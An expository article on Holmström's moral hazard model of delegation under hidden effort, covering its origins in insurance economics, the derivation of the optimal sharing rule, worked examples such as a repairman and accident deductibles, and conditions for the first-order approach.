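# Delegation under hidden action: Holmström's model and its agent-based versions

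## Delegating a task whose effort cannot be seen

A principal-agent problem arises when one person, the principal, pays another, the agent, to do a task and cannot see how hard the agent works. The principal can tie pay only to something she can see, usually the result, which also depends on luck. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, found important elements of agency in essentially every contractual arrangement, including the one between a state and the people it governs. Rasmusen (2005), in *Moral Hazard*, a textbook chapter, lists more everyday pairs, such as an insurer and a policyholder who may or may not guard against theft, a plantation owner and a sharecropper, and bondholders and the stockholders who choose how risky the company's projects will be. Landlord and tenant appear twice, once in each role, because each relies on the other for the upkeep of the building.

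When an employer cannot see a worker's effort, economists call the problem hidden action or moral hazard, a term from insurance. It differs from adverse selection, where the worker knows something the employer doesn't, such as his own ability, before they sign a contract.

Bengt Holmström, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics with Oliver Hart, gave the standard analysis in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). He derived the best rule for sharing an outcome between the principal and the agent when the only unknowns are the agent's effort and the part luck played in the outcome. Since 2019, Stephan Leitner, Friederike Wall and Patrick Reinwald have rebuilt his model as a computer simulation in which the principal and the agent must learn much of what Holmström assumes they know from the start.

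### The order of events

Below, a is the agent's effort, θ is the environment (everything outside the agent's control that affects the outcome), x is the outcome in money, and s(x) is the part of x that the principal pays the agent.

| Step | What happens | What each party knows |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | The principal proposes a sharing rule s(x) | Both know each other's preferences and the odds of every outcome at every level of effort |
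| Acceptance | The agent signs, or takes his best alternative | The same |
| Effort | The agent chooses a | He knows a; she does not; neither knows θ |
| Environment | θ takes its value | Neither sees it |
| Outcome | a and θ together produce x | Both see x |
| Payment | She pays s(x) and keeps x − s(x) | Both see the payment; a remains his secret |

Neither party knows more than the other when they sign the contract. Holmström (2016), in his prize lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, says this symmetry makes the problem one of moral hazard. It also lets the principal put herself in the agent's place and correctly predict his effort under any contract she might offer. But she cannot make his pay depend on his effort, because she would have no evidence to show a court if he fell short. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in their textbook *The Theory of Incentives I*, explain that the theory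 assumes a court will enforce the contract, and that the contract can refer only to things the court can verify.

Rasmusen treats the take-it-or-leave-it offer as a modelling convenience, although it looks like a strong assumption about bargaining power. A theorist who thinks that employers compete for agents can raise the agent's reservation utility, which is the satisfaction he could get elsewhere.

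The agent must also choose his effort before he learns θ. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, study both this case and the case where he learns θ first, like a farmer who checks the sky before deciding how long to work. Holmström's main model covers only the first case.

### Who should carry the risk

Even if the principal could see effort, she would still have to decide whether she or the agent bears the effects of luck, and that depends on how each of them feels about risk. A risk-neutral person cares only about the average amount he will get, while a risk-averse person would accept a lower average for less variation. Economists usually represent risk aversion by a utility function that flattens as pay rises, so that each extra unit of money adds a little less utility than the one before.

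The square root is a simple function of this kind. A sure 36 gives a utility of 6. A coin toss between 0 and 72 also pays 36 on average, but its average utility is only about 4.24, the same as a sure 18. An agent with this utility function would swap the coin toss for any sure sum above 18.

A company with many separate projects, or an insurer with many unconnected policyholders, can expect good and bad luck to roughly cancel out, so the principal can reasonably be treated as risk-neutral. (Holmström's 1979 article also allows her to be risk-averse.) A risk-neutral principal should carry all the risk, because bearing it does not make her worse off, whereas any variation in the agent's pay lowers his utility and forces her to pay him more on average to keep him. If she could observe his effort, she would therefore offer a fixed wage on condition that he works as agreed, with a heavy penalty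 if he does not. This is called a forcing contract, and it achieves the first-best outcome.

When the principal cannot see the agent's effort, a fixed wage fails. The agent dislikes effort and gets the same pay whatever he does, so he does as little as he can. The principal must instead write a contract that meets two conditions. The participation constraint requires the contract to give the agent at least his reservation utility, or he will not sign. The incentive constraint requires the effort she plans on to be the effort he would choose under the contract. The best contract for her that meets both is called the second-best. If the agent is risk-averse, the incentive constraint makes the participation constraint harder to meet, because his pay must vary with the outcome and she must compensate him for that risk.

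### A worked example

A project is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works hard and 0.4 if he does not. His utility is the square root of his pay, minus 2 if he works hard, and his reservation utility is 4.

If the principal can see effort, she can get high effort by paying a wage whose square root, less 2, equals 4. That wage is 36. The project then brings in 80 on average, so her profit is 44. Low effort takes a wage of only 16, but the project then brings in 40 and her profit is 24.

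If the principal cannot see effort and still pays a flat 36, the agent takes it easy and enjoys a utility of 6 instead of 4, while her profit falls to 4. To get hard work, she has to pay more after success than after failure. Let u be the agent's utility from his pay after success and v his utility from his pay after failure. Hard work raises the chance of success by 0.4 and lowers his utility by 2, so the incentive constraint is 0.4(u − v) ≥ 2, and u must exceed v by at least 5. The participation constraint is 0.8u + 0.2v − 2 ≥ 4. The cheapest contract meets both constraints with equality, because a wider gap would add risk she has to pay for, and a higher average would give him more than he needs to accept the job. Solving the two equations gives u = 7 and v = 2. Utility is the square root of pay, so she pays him 49 after success and 4 after failure.

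| Arrangement | Pay after success | Pay after failure | Average pay | Average outcome | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort visible, high effort | 36 | 36 | 36 | 80 | 44 |
| Effort hidden, flat wage of 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 40 | 4 |
| Effort hidden, best contract for high effort | 49 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Low effort at the lowest wage | 16 | 16 | 16 | 40 | 24 |

The principal still prefers high effort, but it costs her 4 more on average because she cannot see it. Laffont and Martimort call this difference between the second-best and the first-best cost the agency cost. The agent gets more money on average, but the extra only makes up for the risk, so his utility is exactly the 4 he could have had elsewhere.

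The size of the agency cost depends on how much the outcome reveals about effort. With square-root utility, the agency cost is p(1 − p)(c/d)², where p is the chance of success under high effort, c is the agent's cost of effort and d is how much high effort raises the chance of success. Here that is 0.16 × 25 = 4. If low effort succeeded with probability 0.5 instead of 0.4, d would fall to 0.3, the payments would have to move further apart, to about 53.8 for success and 0.4 for failure, and the agency cost would rise to about 7.1. Laffont and Martimort get a formula of the same form from a slightly different utility function.

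Hidden effort can also change how much effort the principal asks for. If success is worth 55 instead of 100 and she can see effort, high effort leaves her 8 and low effort leaves her 6, so she wants the agent to work hard. When she cannot see effort, high effort leaves her only 4, so she pays a flat 16 for low effort, and the project usually fails. The same happens for any value of success between 50 and 60. Laffont and Martimort show that with two effort levels the distortion is always towards less effort, but they caution that there is no general rule when the agent has more levels to choose from.

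### When hidden effort costs nothing

The loss in the example requires that the outcome leave effort in doubt and that the agent dislike risk. Without luck, a given effort would always lead to the same outcome, so the principal could infer effort from the outcome. She can also infer it if she sees both the outcome and the environment. Harris and Raviv prove that for any contract based on outcome, environment and effort, there is a contract based only on outcome and environment that serves both parties at least as well.

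A partial version of this is enough. If hard work always succeeded in the example, failure would prove shirking, and the principal could pay 36 after success and 4 after failure. A hard-working agent would never receive the 4, so he would bear no risk, and slacking would give him a utility of 3.6, against 4 from working. Holmström's 1979 article contains a continuous case, in which the outcome equals effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1. Any outcome below the agreed effort proves that the agent worked less than agreed, and a harsh enough penalty for such outcomes restores the first-best. Harris and Raviv had concluded that seeing effort is worthless only when the agent is risk-neutral or the environment is visible, but they considered only payment rules that change smoothly with the outcome, and this penalty makes pay drop suddenly. Holmström excludes such cases from his main analysis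 by assuming, in effect, that effort changes how likely the outcomes are but not which ones are possible. The original example fits that assumption because success and failure can both follow either level of effort.

The problem also disappears if the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that he values money at face value, because he can then buy the whole outcome. Suppose that hard work costs him the equivalent of 20 and that he could earn 16 elsewhere, which keeps the wages for high and low effort at 36 and 16. The principal charges him 44 and lets him keep whatever the project brings in. On average, he ends up with 80 − 44 − 20 = 16 if he works hard and −4 if he slacks, so he works hard and she gets her first-best profit of 44 for certain. Harris and Raviv prove that, in general, no contract with a risk-neutral agent does better than letting him keep the outcome less a fixed sum.

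But the agent loses 44 after a failure. If he has no savings and the principal can never take money from him, the cheapest way to get hard work is to pay 50 after success and nothing after failure. That costs her 40 on average and leaves her with 40, as with the risk-averse agent. This time, however, the agent receives the 4 she loses, since he nets 20 and his alternative would have given him 16. Laffont and Martimort call such a gain a limited-liability rent. In the theory, then, hidden effort is expensive for two separate reasons, risk aversion and lack of wealth, and Holmström's model is about the first.

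### Where the model came from

The trade-off between spreading risk and giving incentives came out of the economics of insurance. Richard Zeckhauser's *Medical Insurance* (1970) observed that a policy which pays more when the patient spends more encourages overspending, and concluded that the best available plan is a compromise between insurance and incentives. Spence and Zeckhauser's *Insurance, Information, and Individual Action* (1971) tied this compromise to what the insurer can monitor. An insurer who sees both what the insured person does and the return he gets can dictate the action by making every other choice ruinous, and can then insure him completely. An insurer who sees only the return has to give up some of the insurance and leave the insured person better off when the return is high, because otherwise he would take no costly action.

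Ross named the general problem in 1973. Mitnick reports in *Papers on the Theory of Agency* that he independently developed an institutional version the same year. In Ross's model, the agent's fee depends on the payoff, and the market sets a minimum utility for the agent. The agent doesn't dislike the act itself. As Harris and Raviv point out, he and the principal disagree only because their attitudes to risk differ. If the agent also dislikes effort, the problem includes how hard he works as well as which gamble he takes.

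James Mirrlees took up that question in the mid-1970s, and Holmström, in his lecture, credits him with the first general study of how to motivate an agent to work diligently. The central paper, *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, dates from 1975 but was not published in a journal until much later (Mirrlees, 1999). Mirrlees also changed how theorists write the problem down. Instead of tracking θ, he treated the agent as choosing a probability distribution over outcomes, as the agent in the example does when he chooses between an 80 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of success. Harris and Raviv submitted their paper in December 1976, and Holmström finished the dissertation behind his own article a year later. Holmström's article starts from a slightly modified version of Mirrlees's model, with a continuous range of outcomes and effort instead of two of each.

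## Deriving the optimal sharing rule

The project worth 100 had two effort levels and two outcomes, so two equations were enough to find the contract. In Holmström's model, the agent can choose any effort in a range, and the outcome x can be any amount of money. The principal therefore has to choose a function s(x) that sets the payment for every possible outcome, together with the effort a that goes with that function.

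Holmström writes the agent's utility as U(s) − V(a), where U is the utility from pay s and V is the disutility of effort a. The agent is risk-averse, and V always rises with effort. In *Lecture Slides* (2016), Holmström answers the objection that people like to do some work by noting that the results also hold if the agent would choose to do a certain amount for its own sake. As long as the principal wants more than that, additional effort still lowers the agent's utility.

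### The programme

For a risk-neutral principal, Holmström's programme (a maximisation problem with constraints) is to choose s(x) and a so as to

maximise E[x − s(x)]

subject to

E[U(s(x))] − V(a) ≥ R (participation constraint)

a gives the agent the highest E[U(s(x))] − V(a) of all the efforts open to him (incentive constraint).

Here E is the average over luck and R is the agent's reservation utility. The principal chooses a only as a planned effort, since the agent does the work. The model assumes that if the agent is indifferent between two efforts, he picks the one the principal prefers.

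The programme gives the principal everything above R. One could instead maximise the agent's utility while guaranteeing the principal a minimum profit. Holmström notes in his slides that both versions produce the same set of efficient contracts, so the form of the best rule does not depend on which party has the bargaining power.

### Dropping the environment

The averages in the programme depend on θ, and earlier economists worked with θ directly. When the agent works slightly harder, x rises slightly for each value of θ, and his pay rises by that amount times the slope of s(x). His condition for the best effort contains this slope, so these economists had to assume that the best rule has a slope everywhere. This excludes contracts that pay a bonus above a target, because they have no slope at the target.

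Mirrlees removed θ from the problem by working directly with the distribution of x. Once the agent has chosen a, the distribution of θ determines the distribution of x, which is enough to calculate expected pay and expected utility. Suppose x = aθ, where θ is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The probability that x is below z is the probability that θ is below z/a, which is 1 − e^(−z/a). Harder work lowers this probability for every positive z.

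In general, let f(x,a) be the probability density of outcome x when effort is a, and let f_a(x,a) be the rate at which this density changes as effort rises. Holmström assumes that more effort shifts the distribution towards higher outcomes. Total probability is always one, so increases in the density at some outcomes must balance decreases at others, and f_a integrates to zero over all outcomes.

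The agent's average utility is now ∫U(s(x))f(x,a)dx − V(a). When he changes his effort, f changes and s(x) stays as the contract fixed it, so the slope of s(x) never appears. At his best effort,

∫U(s(x))f_a(x,a)dx = V′(a).

The left side is the utility the agent gains from slightly more effort, and the right side is the disutility of that extra effort. Holmström replaces the incentive constraint with this single equation. The original constraint compares a with every other effort, while the equation accounts only for efforts very close to a. Mirrlees showed that the equation can therefore lead to a wrong answer.

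### The optimality condition

The standard way to solve such a problem is Lagrange's method, which puts a price, called a multiplier, on each constraint. Let λ be the multiplier on the participation constraint and μ the multiplier on the equation for effort. The principal then maximises

∫(x − s(x))f dx + λ[∫U(s(x))f dx − V(a) − R] + μ[∫U(s(x))f_a dx − V′(a)].

The payment at one outcome has no effect on the terms for any other outcome, so she can choose s(x) separately for each x. Suppose that she promises a little more money at x. For each unit of money, this costs her f on average. It raises the agent's average utility by U′(s)f, which is worth λU′(s)f to her. It also changes his incentive to work by U′(s)f_a, which is worth μU′(s)f_a. At the best payment, the cost and the benefits cancel out:

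−f + λU′(s)f + μU′(s)f_a = 0.

Dividing by U′(s)f gives the optimality condition:

1/U′(s(x)) = λ + μ f_a(x,a)/f(x,a).

The left side is the amount of money it takes to give the agent one more unit of utility when his pay is s(x). This amount rises with pay because he is risk-averse, so the principal pays more wherever the right side is larger. If she is risk-averse too, the 1 on the left becomes her marginal utility. Holmström also sets a lower limit on pay to reflect the agent's wealth and an upper limit to reflect the principal's. Where the formula gives a value outside these limits, pay is set at the nearer limit.

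Holmström's prize lecture uses a two-effort version of this condition, and the contract for the project worth 100 satisfies it. The ratio f_a/f becomes 1 − f_L/f_H, where f_L and f_H are the probabilities of the outcome under low and high effort. This equals 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for success and 1 − 0.6/0.2 = −2 for failure. The agent's utility from pay is √s, so 1/U′(s) is 2√s, which is 14 at the payment of 49 and 4 at the payment of 4. The condition then requires λ + 0.5μ = 14 and λ − 2μ = 4, so λ = 12 and μ = 4.

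### What the multipliers mean

λ is the cost to the principal of raising the agent's reservation utility by one unit. In the project example, she could meet a slightly higher R by raising his utility by the same small amount after success and after failure. That would cost her 14 per unit of utility with probability 0.8 and 4 with probability 0.2, which averages 12. The same is true in general. The ratio f_a/f averages zero over all outcomes, so if we average both sides of the condition, λ equals the average of 1/U′(s(x)). It is positive because the principal always has to pay for the agent's utility. If he were getting more than R, she could cut his utility equally at every outcome, which would save money without changing his incentives.

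μ is the cost of making the incentive stronger. If hard work had to beat slacking by slightly more, the principal would have to move the payments for success and failure further apart, and in the example this would cost her 4 for each extra unit of utility.

If μ were zero, 1/U′(s) would equal λ at every outcome and the agent would receive a constant wage, which is the first-best way to share risk with a risk-neutral principal. Stole's *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (1993) gives the general version, the Borch rule, under which the ratio of the two parties' marginal utilities is the same at every outcome.

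μ cannot be zero, however. Georgiadis, in *Module 5*, a set of lecture notes, gives a short proof for a risk-neutral principal. Call the constant wage that corresponds to λ the benchmark wage. If μ were negative, the agent would get less than the benchmark at outcomes that effort makes more likely, and more than the benchmark at outcomes that effort makes less likely. Working harder would then lower his average utility from pay. If μ were zero, working harder would leave it unchanged. In either case he would gain nothing from effort, and since effort is costly he would want to do less than the principal planned.

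Holmström's Proposition 1 proves that μ is positive even when the principal is risk-averse, and gives the result another meaning: under the second-best contract, the principal would like the agent to work harder than he does. This follows from the condition for the best a,

∫(x − s(x))f_a dx + μ[∫U(s(x))f_aa dx − V″(a)] = 0,

where f_aa is the rate at which f_a itself changes with effort. The first term is the principal's gain if the agent worked slightly harder under the same contract. The bracket is negative, because a is the best choice for the agent and his utility must fall away on either side of it. Since μ is positive, the principal's gain must be positive too. She doesn't ask for the extra effort because she would have to strengthen his incentives to get it, and that would expose him to more risk.

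The second-best is therefore also strictly worse than the first-best. With a positive μ, pay could be constant only if f_a/f were the same at every outcome. Because f_a/f averages zero, it would have to be zero everywhere, and effort would then have no effect on the outcome. So pay must vary, and the principal has to compensate the agent for the variation. Holmström notes that this result depends on the agent disliking effort. If the agent did not mind working up to some limit and could not exceed it, he would work up to the limit for a constant wage, and the first-best would be possible.

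### The likelihood ratio

Holmström gives two interpretations of f_a/f. One treats it as a benefit-cost ratio. The principal gives up some risk-sharing whenever pay differs from the benchmark wage. Changing pay at an outcome has a stronger effect on the agent's incentive to work when f_a is larger there in absolute value. When f is larger, the change applies more often and she loses more risk-sharing. She should therefore change pay most where f_a is large in absolute value compared with f. *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, a 2022 survey by Georgiadis, describes the outcomes that deserve large payments as informative but rare.

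The other interpretation comes from statistics, where f_a/f, the slope of the logarithm of f with respect to a, is used to estimate an unknown a from an observed x. If the slope is positive, the outcome would have been more likely had the agent worked a little harder, and Holmström shows that the agent then gets at least the benchmark wage. If it is negative, the outcome would have been more likely had the agent worked a little less, and the agent gets less than the benchmark wage.

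The agent's pay depends on the evidence the outcome gives about effort, so a better outcome does not always mean higher pay. Stole gives an example with three outcomes. The last row of the table shows the best contract for the agent from the project example.

| | Low outcome | Middle outcome | High outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if he works hard | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability if he slacks | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
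| 1 − f_L/f_H | −0.25 | −3 | 0.8 |
| Pay | 31.3 | 1.4 | 53.1 |

The middle outcome is four times as likely if the agent slacks as if he works, so the contract pays him almost nothing for it. The low outcome is nearly as likely either way, so it pays him 31.3, not far below the 36 he would get if the principal could see his effort. This contract works only if the agent cannot destroy output. If he could, he would turn every middle outcome into a low one to collect the higher wage.

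Holmström admits that the statistical interpretation is not quite accurate. The principal has already predicted the agent's effort from the contract, so she learns nothing new about it from the outcome. She has to reward and punish him as if she were still trying to infer his effort, because otherwise he would not work. Stole explains that she must also commit to the contract. In the project example, once the agent has worked hard, she could offer him a certain payment of 36 instead of the uncertain payment of 49 or 4. He would be just as well off, and she would save 4 on average. But if he expected that offer, he would not work hard.

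### The repairman

Holmström illustrates the condition with a machine repairman. The outcome x is proportional to the time until the machine breaks down. It has an exponential distribution whose mean is the repairman's effort a, so f(x,a) = (1/a)e^(−x/a). The repairman's utility from pay is U(s) = 2√s, and his disutility of effort is V(a) = a². The principal is risk-neutral.

The logarithm of f is −log a − x/a, and its slope with respect to a is −1/a + x/a², so

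f_a/f = (x − a)/a².

A machine that lasts longer than average is evidence of effort and one that breaks down early is evidence against it. Since U′(s) = 1/√s, the left side of the optimality condition is √s, and

√s(x) = λ + μ(x − a)/a².

The incentive constraint determines μ. If the repairman puts in some other effort e, x averages e and his average utility from pay is 2λ + 2μ(e − a)/a². Each extra unit of effort therefore adds 2μ/a². At e = a it costs him 2a, so μ = a³. Holmström remarks that one would expect μ to rise with a, because it costs more to induce more effort. The sharing rule becomes

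s(x) = [λ + a(x − a)]².

The remaining step is to find a from the principal's own condition. Under a given contract, a little more effort would raise the average outcome by 1 per unit and average pay by 2λa + 2a³, so her gain is 1 − 2λa − 2a³. The bracket in her condition is −2, because the repairman's average utility from pay rises in a straight line with effort and V″ is 2. The condition is therefore 1 − 2λa − 2a³ − 2a³ = 0, or

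4a³ + 2λa = 1.

Holmström sets λ = 1/2, which gives a = 1/2 and

s(x) = (1/4 + x/2)².

Under this contract the repairman's utility from any effort e is 1/2 + e − e². It has a single peak at e = 1/2, where it equals 3/4, so checking only nearby efforts was enough in this case. If the principal could see his effort, λ = 1/2 would give a constant wage of 1/4 and an effort of 1.

### How much hidden effort costs

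Holmström compares the two arrangements using a welfare measure, the principal's average profit plus λ times the repairman's utility. Welfare is 9/16 when effort is hidden and 3/4 when it is visible. λ is the same in both cases, but the repairman's utility is 3/4 with hidden effort and 2 × 1/2 − 1 = 0 with visible effort. The principal's profit is 3/16 with hidden effort and 3/4 with visible effort, and a good part of that difference goes to the repairman when effort is hidden.

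The cost of hidden effort to the principal is the difference between her payoffs when effort is observable and when it is hidden, with the repairman's utility held constant. Holmström's article does not make this comparison, but it can be worked out from his example. If the repairman must get a utility of 3/4 and the principal can see his effort a, she pays him a wage w for which 2√w − a² = 3/4, so w = ((3/4 + a²)/2)². Maximising a − w gives a³ + 0.75a = 1, so a is about 0.756.

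| | Effort | Average pay | Principal's profit | Repairman's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort hidden, λ = 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| Effort visible, λ = 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Effort visible, same utility as when hidden | 0.756 | 0.437 | 0.319 | 0.75 |

Hidden effort costs the principal about 0.13, or two-fifths of the 0.319 she could otherwise have earned. Part of this loss is the extra pay that compensates the agent for risk, which averages a⁴ for effort a, or 0.0625 at a = 1/2. The rest, about 0.07, is profit she loses by settling for less effort. If she insisted on 0.756, the extra pay would be about 0.327 and would take all her profit, so she asks for much less when effort is hidden.

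### The shape of the rule

The repairman's pay is a convex function of the outcome, so it rises faster as the outcome increases. He gets 1/16 if the machine breaks down at once, 1/4 if it lasts for the average time of 1/2, and 9/16 if it lasts until 1. His pay can fall at most 3/16 below the benchmark of 1/4 but can rise above it without limit.

Holmström explains this by how often each outcome occurs. About 63 per cent of machines break down before the average time, so large penalties for early breakdowns would expose the repairman to a lot of risk. Few machines last a long time, so the principal can reward long life generously at little cost. Once x is above 1.5, which happens about 5 per cent of the time, each further unit of x raises the repairman's pay by more than one unit, so the principal would be better off if the machine broke down sooner.

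Holmström says that the convex shape may be surprising, given the benefits of sharing risk, but is not exceptional. The shape depends on the agent's utility function as well as on how luck is distributed. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (Azevedo and Wolff, 2025) lists the function that turns the right side of the optimality condition into pay for several common utility functions. The table applies these functions to a machine like the repairman's and leaves out the agent's other wealth. In it, z = λ + μ(x − a)/a², which rises linearly with x.

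| Utility from pay | 1/U′(s) | Pay | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2√s | √s | z² | Convex |
| log s | s | z | Straight line |
| −1/s | s² | √z | Concave |
| −e^(−s) | e^s | log z | Concave |

A linear contract is therefore optimal only for certain combinations of utility function and outcome distribution. Logarithmic utility gives a linear contract here because the likelihood ratio of an exponential distribution is linear in x. Azevedo and Wolff show that the likelihood ratio is also linear for the normal and Poisson distributions, among others.

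They also require that the agent never pays the principal. With logarithmic utility, the best contract then often looks like a stock option, paying the agent nothing up to some outcome and a fixed share of everything above it. The repairman's contract has a similar limit, because √s cannot be negative. This limit has no effect at λ = 1/2, where he gets 1/16 even if the machine breaks down at once. If λ were below about 0.3, the formula for √s would be negative for the shortest-lived machines, and the best contract would pay him nothing for them.

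### Why accident insurance has a deductible

Holmström's condition gives a reason for the deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays himself. The insurer is the principal, the policyholder is the agent, and a is the care he takes to avoid an accident. The outcome x is zero if there is no accident and minus the damage if there is one. There is a sizeable probability that x is exactly zero, while the damage from an accident can be any amount. The condition still applies, with f(0,a) as the probability of no accident.

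Holmström assumes that more care makes every size of accident less likely. The likelihood ratio is then positive when there is no accident and negative for any accident, however small. So even a very small accident has to lower the policyholder's wealth by a discrete amount, which is the deductible.

Suppose a policyholder has an accident with probability 0.1 if he is careful and 0.2 if he is careless, and his care has no effect on how bad the accident is. The two-effort version of the ratio is 1 − 0.8/0.9, or about 0.11, without an accident and 1 − 0.2/0.1 = −1 with one, whether the damage is 500 or 50,000. The size of the damage gives no further information about how careful he was, so his wealth should not depend on it. A risk-neutral insurer should therefore pay for all the damage except a fixed deductible. This is the second half of Holmström's Proposition 2, and the first half is that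 the best policy always contains a deductible.

If care also makes accidents less severe, large losses are stronger evidence of carelessness than small ones. The policyholder should then pay a deductible plus a part of the remaining damage that grows with the loss, a form of co-insurance. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, survey the choice between deductibles and co-insurance and note that the insurance problem in its most general form is identical to the principal-agent problem.

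Kenneth Arrow had already shown that deductibles can be optimal even without moral hazard, for example when the insurer adds a charge to the premium on top of the expected losses.

Holmström's contract has a practical problem when only the policyholder knows that an accident has happened. With a deductible of 300, he would lose 300 even if the damage were only 100, so he would not report it and would pay for the repair himself. Holmström's solution is to have him bear the smaller of the damage and the amount the contract would have charged him.

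## When the derivation holds and when no best contract exists

Holmström replaces the full incentive constraint with an equation for the agent's effort, a shortcut economists call the first-order approach. It worked for the repairman because his utility has a single peak. In other problems the equation can give an effort the agent would never choose, and some problems have no best contract.

### How the equation can pick the wrong effort

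The equation requires the agent's utility to be level at the planned effort. Utility is level at its highest peak, but also at any lower peak and at the bottom of a dip.

Ke and Ryan (2018), in *A general solution method for moral hazard problems*, adapt an example from Mirrlees that is small enough to solve by hand. The principal chooses a single number z instead of a payment for every outcome, and the agent chooses an action a between −2 and 2. She gets za − 2a². He gets −za − (a² − 1)², and his reservation utility is −2. His utility is level wherever z = 4a(1 − a²). Putting this into her payoff gives 2a² − 4a⁴, which is highest when a = 1/2 and z = 3/2 (or when both have a minus sign). At z = 3/2 his utility is level at three actions:

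| Action | Agent's utility | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| −1.15 | 1.62 | −4.38 |
| 0.50 | −1.313 | 0.25 |
| 0.65 | −1.309 | 0.13 |

Using the shortcut, the principal would expect an action of 0.5 and a payoff of 0.25. But 0.5 is a local minimum of the agent's utility, so he would choose −1.15 instead, and she would lose 4.38. The true solution is z = 0, where the agent is indifferent between −1 and 1 and the principal gets −2 either way.

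Holmström acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote. He says that his derivation has to assume that the agent has only one best effort under the optimal contract, that this seems very hard to check except in specific problems, and that he must leave the question open. The assumption fails in the example because the agent has two best actions at z = 0. The slightest change in z makes him prefer one of them, and an equation about small changes in effort cannot account for that jump.

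### Rogerson's two conditions

Rogerson's *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems* (1985) identified conditions under which this approach is valid. Mirrlees stated the same conditions in 1976, but Stole notes that Mirrlees's proof contained a subtle omission.

The monotone likelihood ratio property requires f_a/f to rise with x, so that a higher outcome is always stronger evidence of effort. The optimality condition then implies that pay also rises with the outcome. The property excludes cases like the one with three outcomes, where the middle outcome was the strongest evidence of low effort. It also excludes some bell-shaped distributions with fat tails, such as Student's t, where an extremely bad outcome is only weak evidence about effort because extreme luck is fairly common.

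Convexity of the distribution function requires that F(x,a), the probability that the outcome is x or less when effort is a, be a convex function of a for every x. Effort then has diminishing returns, in the sense that each extra unit raises the chance of exceeding any given outcome by no more than the one before.

Treating the agent's pay as a series of small bonuses, one for each level of outcome he passes, shows why the two conditions are enough. His average utility from pay is a fixed amount plus, for each level, the utility that bonus adds times his chance of passing the level. The likelihood ratio property makes every bonus positive, and convexity makes each chance rise with effort at a diminishing rate, so his average utility from pay also rises at a diminishing rate. If the disutility of effort rises at an increasing rate, his utility from pay minus that disutility has only one peak,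 and the effort at which its slope is zero must be the agent's best choice.

This argument works only if pay rises with the outcome, which requires μ to be positive. Holmström's proof that μ is positive assumes that the agent's utility falls on either side of a, so using it here would assume the conclusion. Rogerson avoided this circularity by relaxing the equation to an inequality, which requires only that the agent would not gain from working slightly less. The multiplier on such an inequality cannot be negative. He then showed that the inequality holds as an equality at the solution.

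### Why convexity is hard to satisfy

Suppose the outcome is effort plus normally distributed luck with a standard deviation of 1, and the target is 3. Raising effort from 1 to 2 raises the chance of beating the target from about 2 to 16 per cent, and raising it from 2 to 3 raises the chance to 50 per cent. Returns to effort are increasing, so the convexity condition fails. Stole points out that when luck is simply added to effort, the condition requires larger values of luck to be more likely than smaller ones.

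The repairman's case also fails the condition. The chance that his machine lasts beyond 2 is about 0.03 per cent at effort 0.25, 1.8 per cent at 0.5, and 7 per cent at 0.75. The shortcut still gives the right answer for him, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Conlon's *Two New Conditions Supporting the First-Order Approach* (2009) argues that convexity must fail when the principal's signal becomes very accurate. If the outcome almost equals effort, the chance of beating a target is close to zero for effort below the target and close to one for effort above it, so it does not show the diminishing returns to effort that convexity requires.

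Jewitt (1988), in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, criticised the condition as too restrictive. His alternative requires only the area under F up to each x to be convex in a, but it also requires the agent's utility from pay to be a concave function of the outcome. Kirkegaard (2013), in *Local Incentive Compatibility in Moral Hazard Problems*, compares this with the choice between two gambles. Everyone who likes money prefers a gamble with a better chance of beating every target, but ranking a wider range of gambles requires assuming that people also dislike risk. Kirkegaard shows that neither Rogerson's nor Jewitt's condition can be weakened without assuming more about the shape of the contract.

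The repairman example meets Jewitt's conditions. The area under F up to x is x − a(1 − e^(−x/a)), which is convex in a. His pay is a convex function of the outcome, but his utility from it is 1/2 + x, which is linear and therefore weakly concave. Jewitt's requirement on the utility function also holds for log s, for −e^(−s), and for any constant relative risk aversion of at least 1/2, the value for the square root.

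Both conditions are harder to apply when the principal sees several signals of effort. Kirkegaard (2017), in *A unifying approach to incentive compatibility in moral hazard problems*, found versions of them for independent signals that do not become more restrictive as the number of signals grows. The shortcut may therefore be valid with many rough signals even if it fails with one very accurate signal that is as informative as all of them together.

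### The cheapest contract for each effort

*An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Grossman and Hart, 1983) does not use the shortcut. For each effort, it finds the cheapest contract that makes the agent choose that effort over every other. The principal then picks the effort with the highest average outcome minus the cost of its contract.

In the project worth 100, the old contract of 49 after success and 4 after failure no longer induces hard work if the agent can also choose a middle effort that succeeds with probability 0.6 and lowers his utility by 0.5. Under that contract, hard work gives him a utility of 4, but the middle effort gives him 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 − 0.5 = 4.5.

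To get hard work, the principal must now deter the middle effort as well as slacking. Moving from middle to high effort raises the chance of success by 0.2 and the agent's disutility of effort by 1.5, so the utility gap between success and failure must be at least 7.5. Deterring slacking alone required a gap of only 5. A gap of 2.5 is enough to get the middle effort.

| Effort | Pay after success | Pay after failure | Average pay | Average outcome | Profit |
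|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 16 | 16 | 40 | 24 |
| Middle | 30.25 | 9 | 21.75 | 60 | 38.25 |
| High | 56.25 | 0 | 45 | 80 | 35 |

She chooses the middle effort, although she would choose hard work, for a profit of 44, if she could see it.

With more outcomes and efforts, finding the cheapest contract could be difficult, because the agent's utility is a curved function of money. Grossman and Hart solved this by having the principal choose the agent's utility at each outcome instead of the payment. The constraints are then linear in these utilities, and the cost of giving him utility u (u² in this example) is convex, so any contract that cannot be improved by small changes is the cheapest one.

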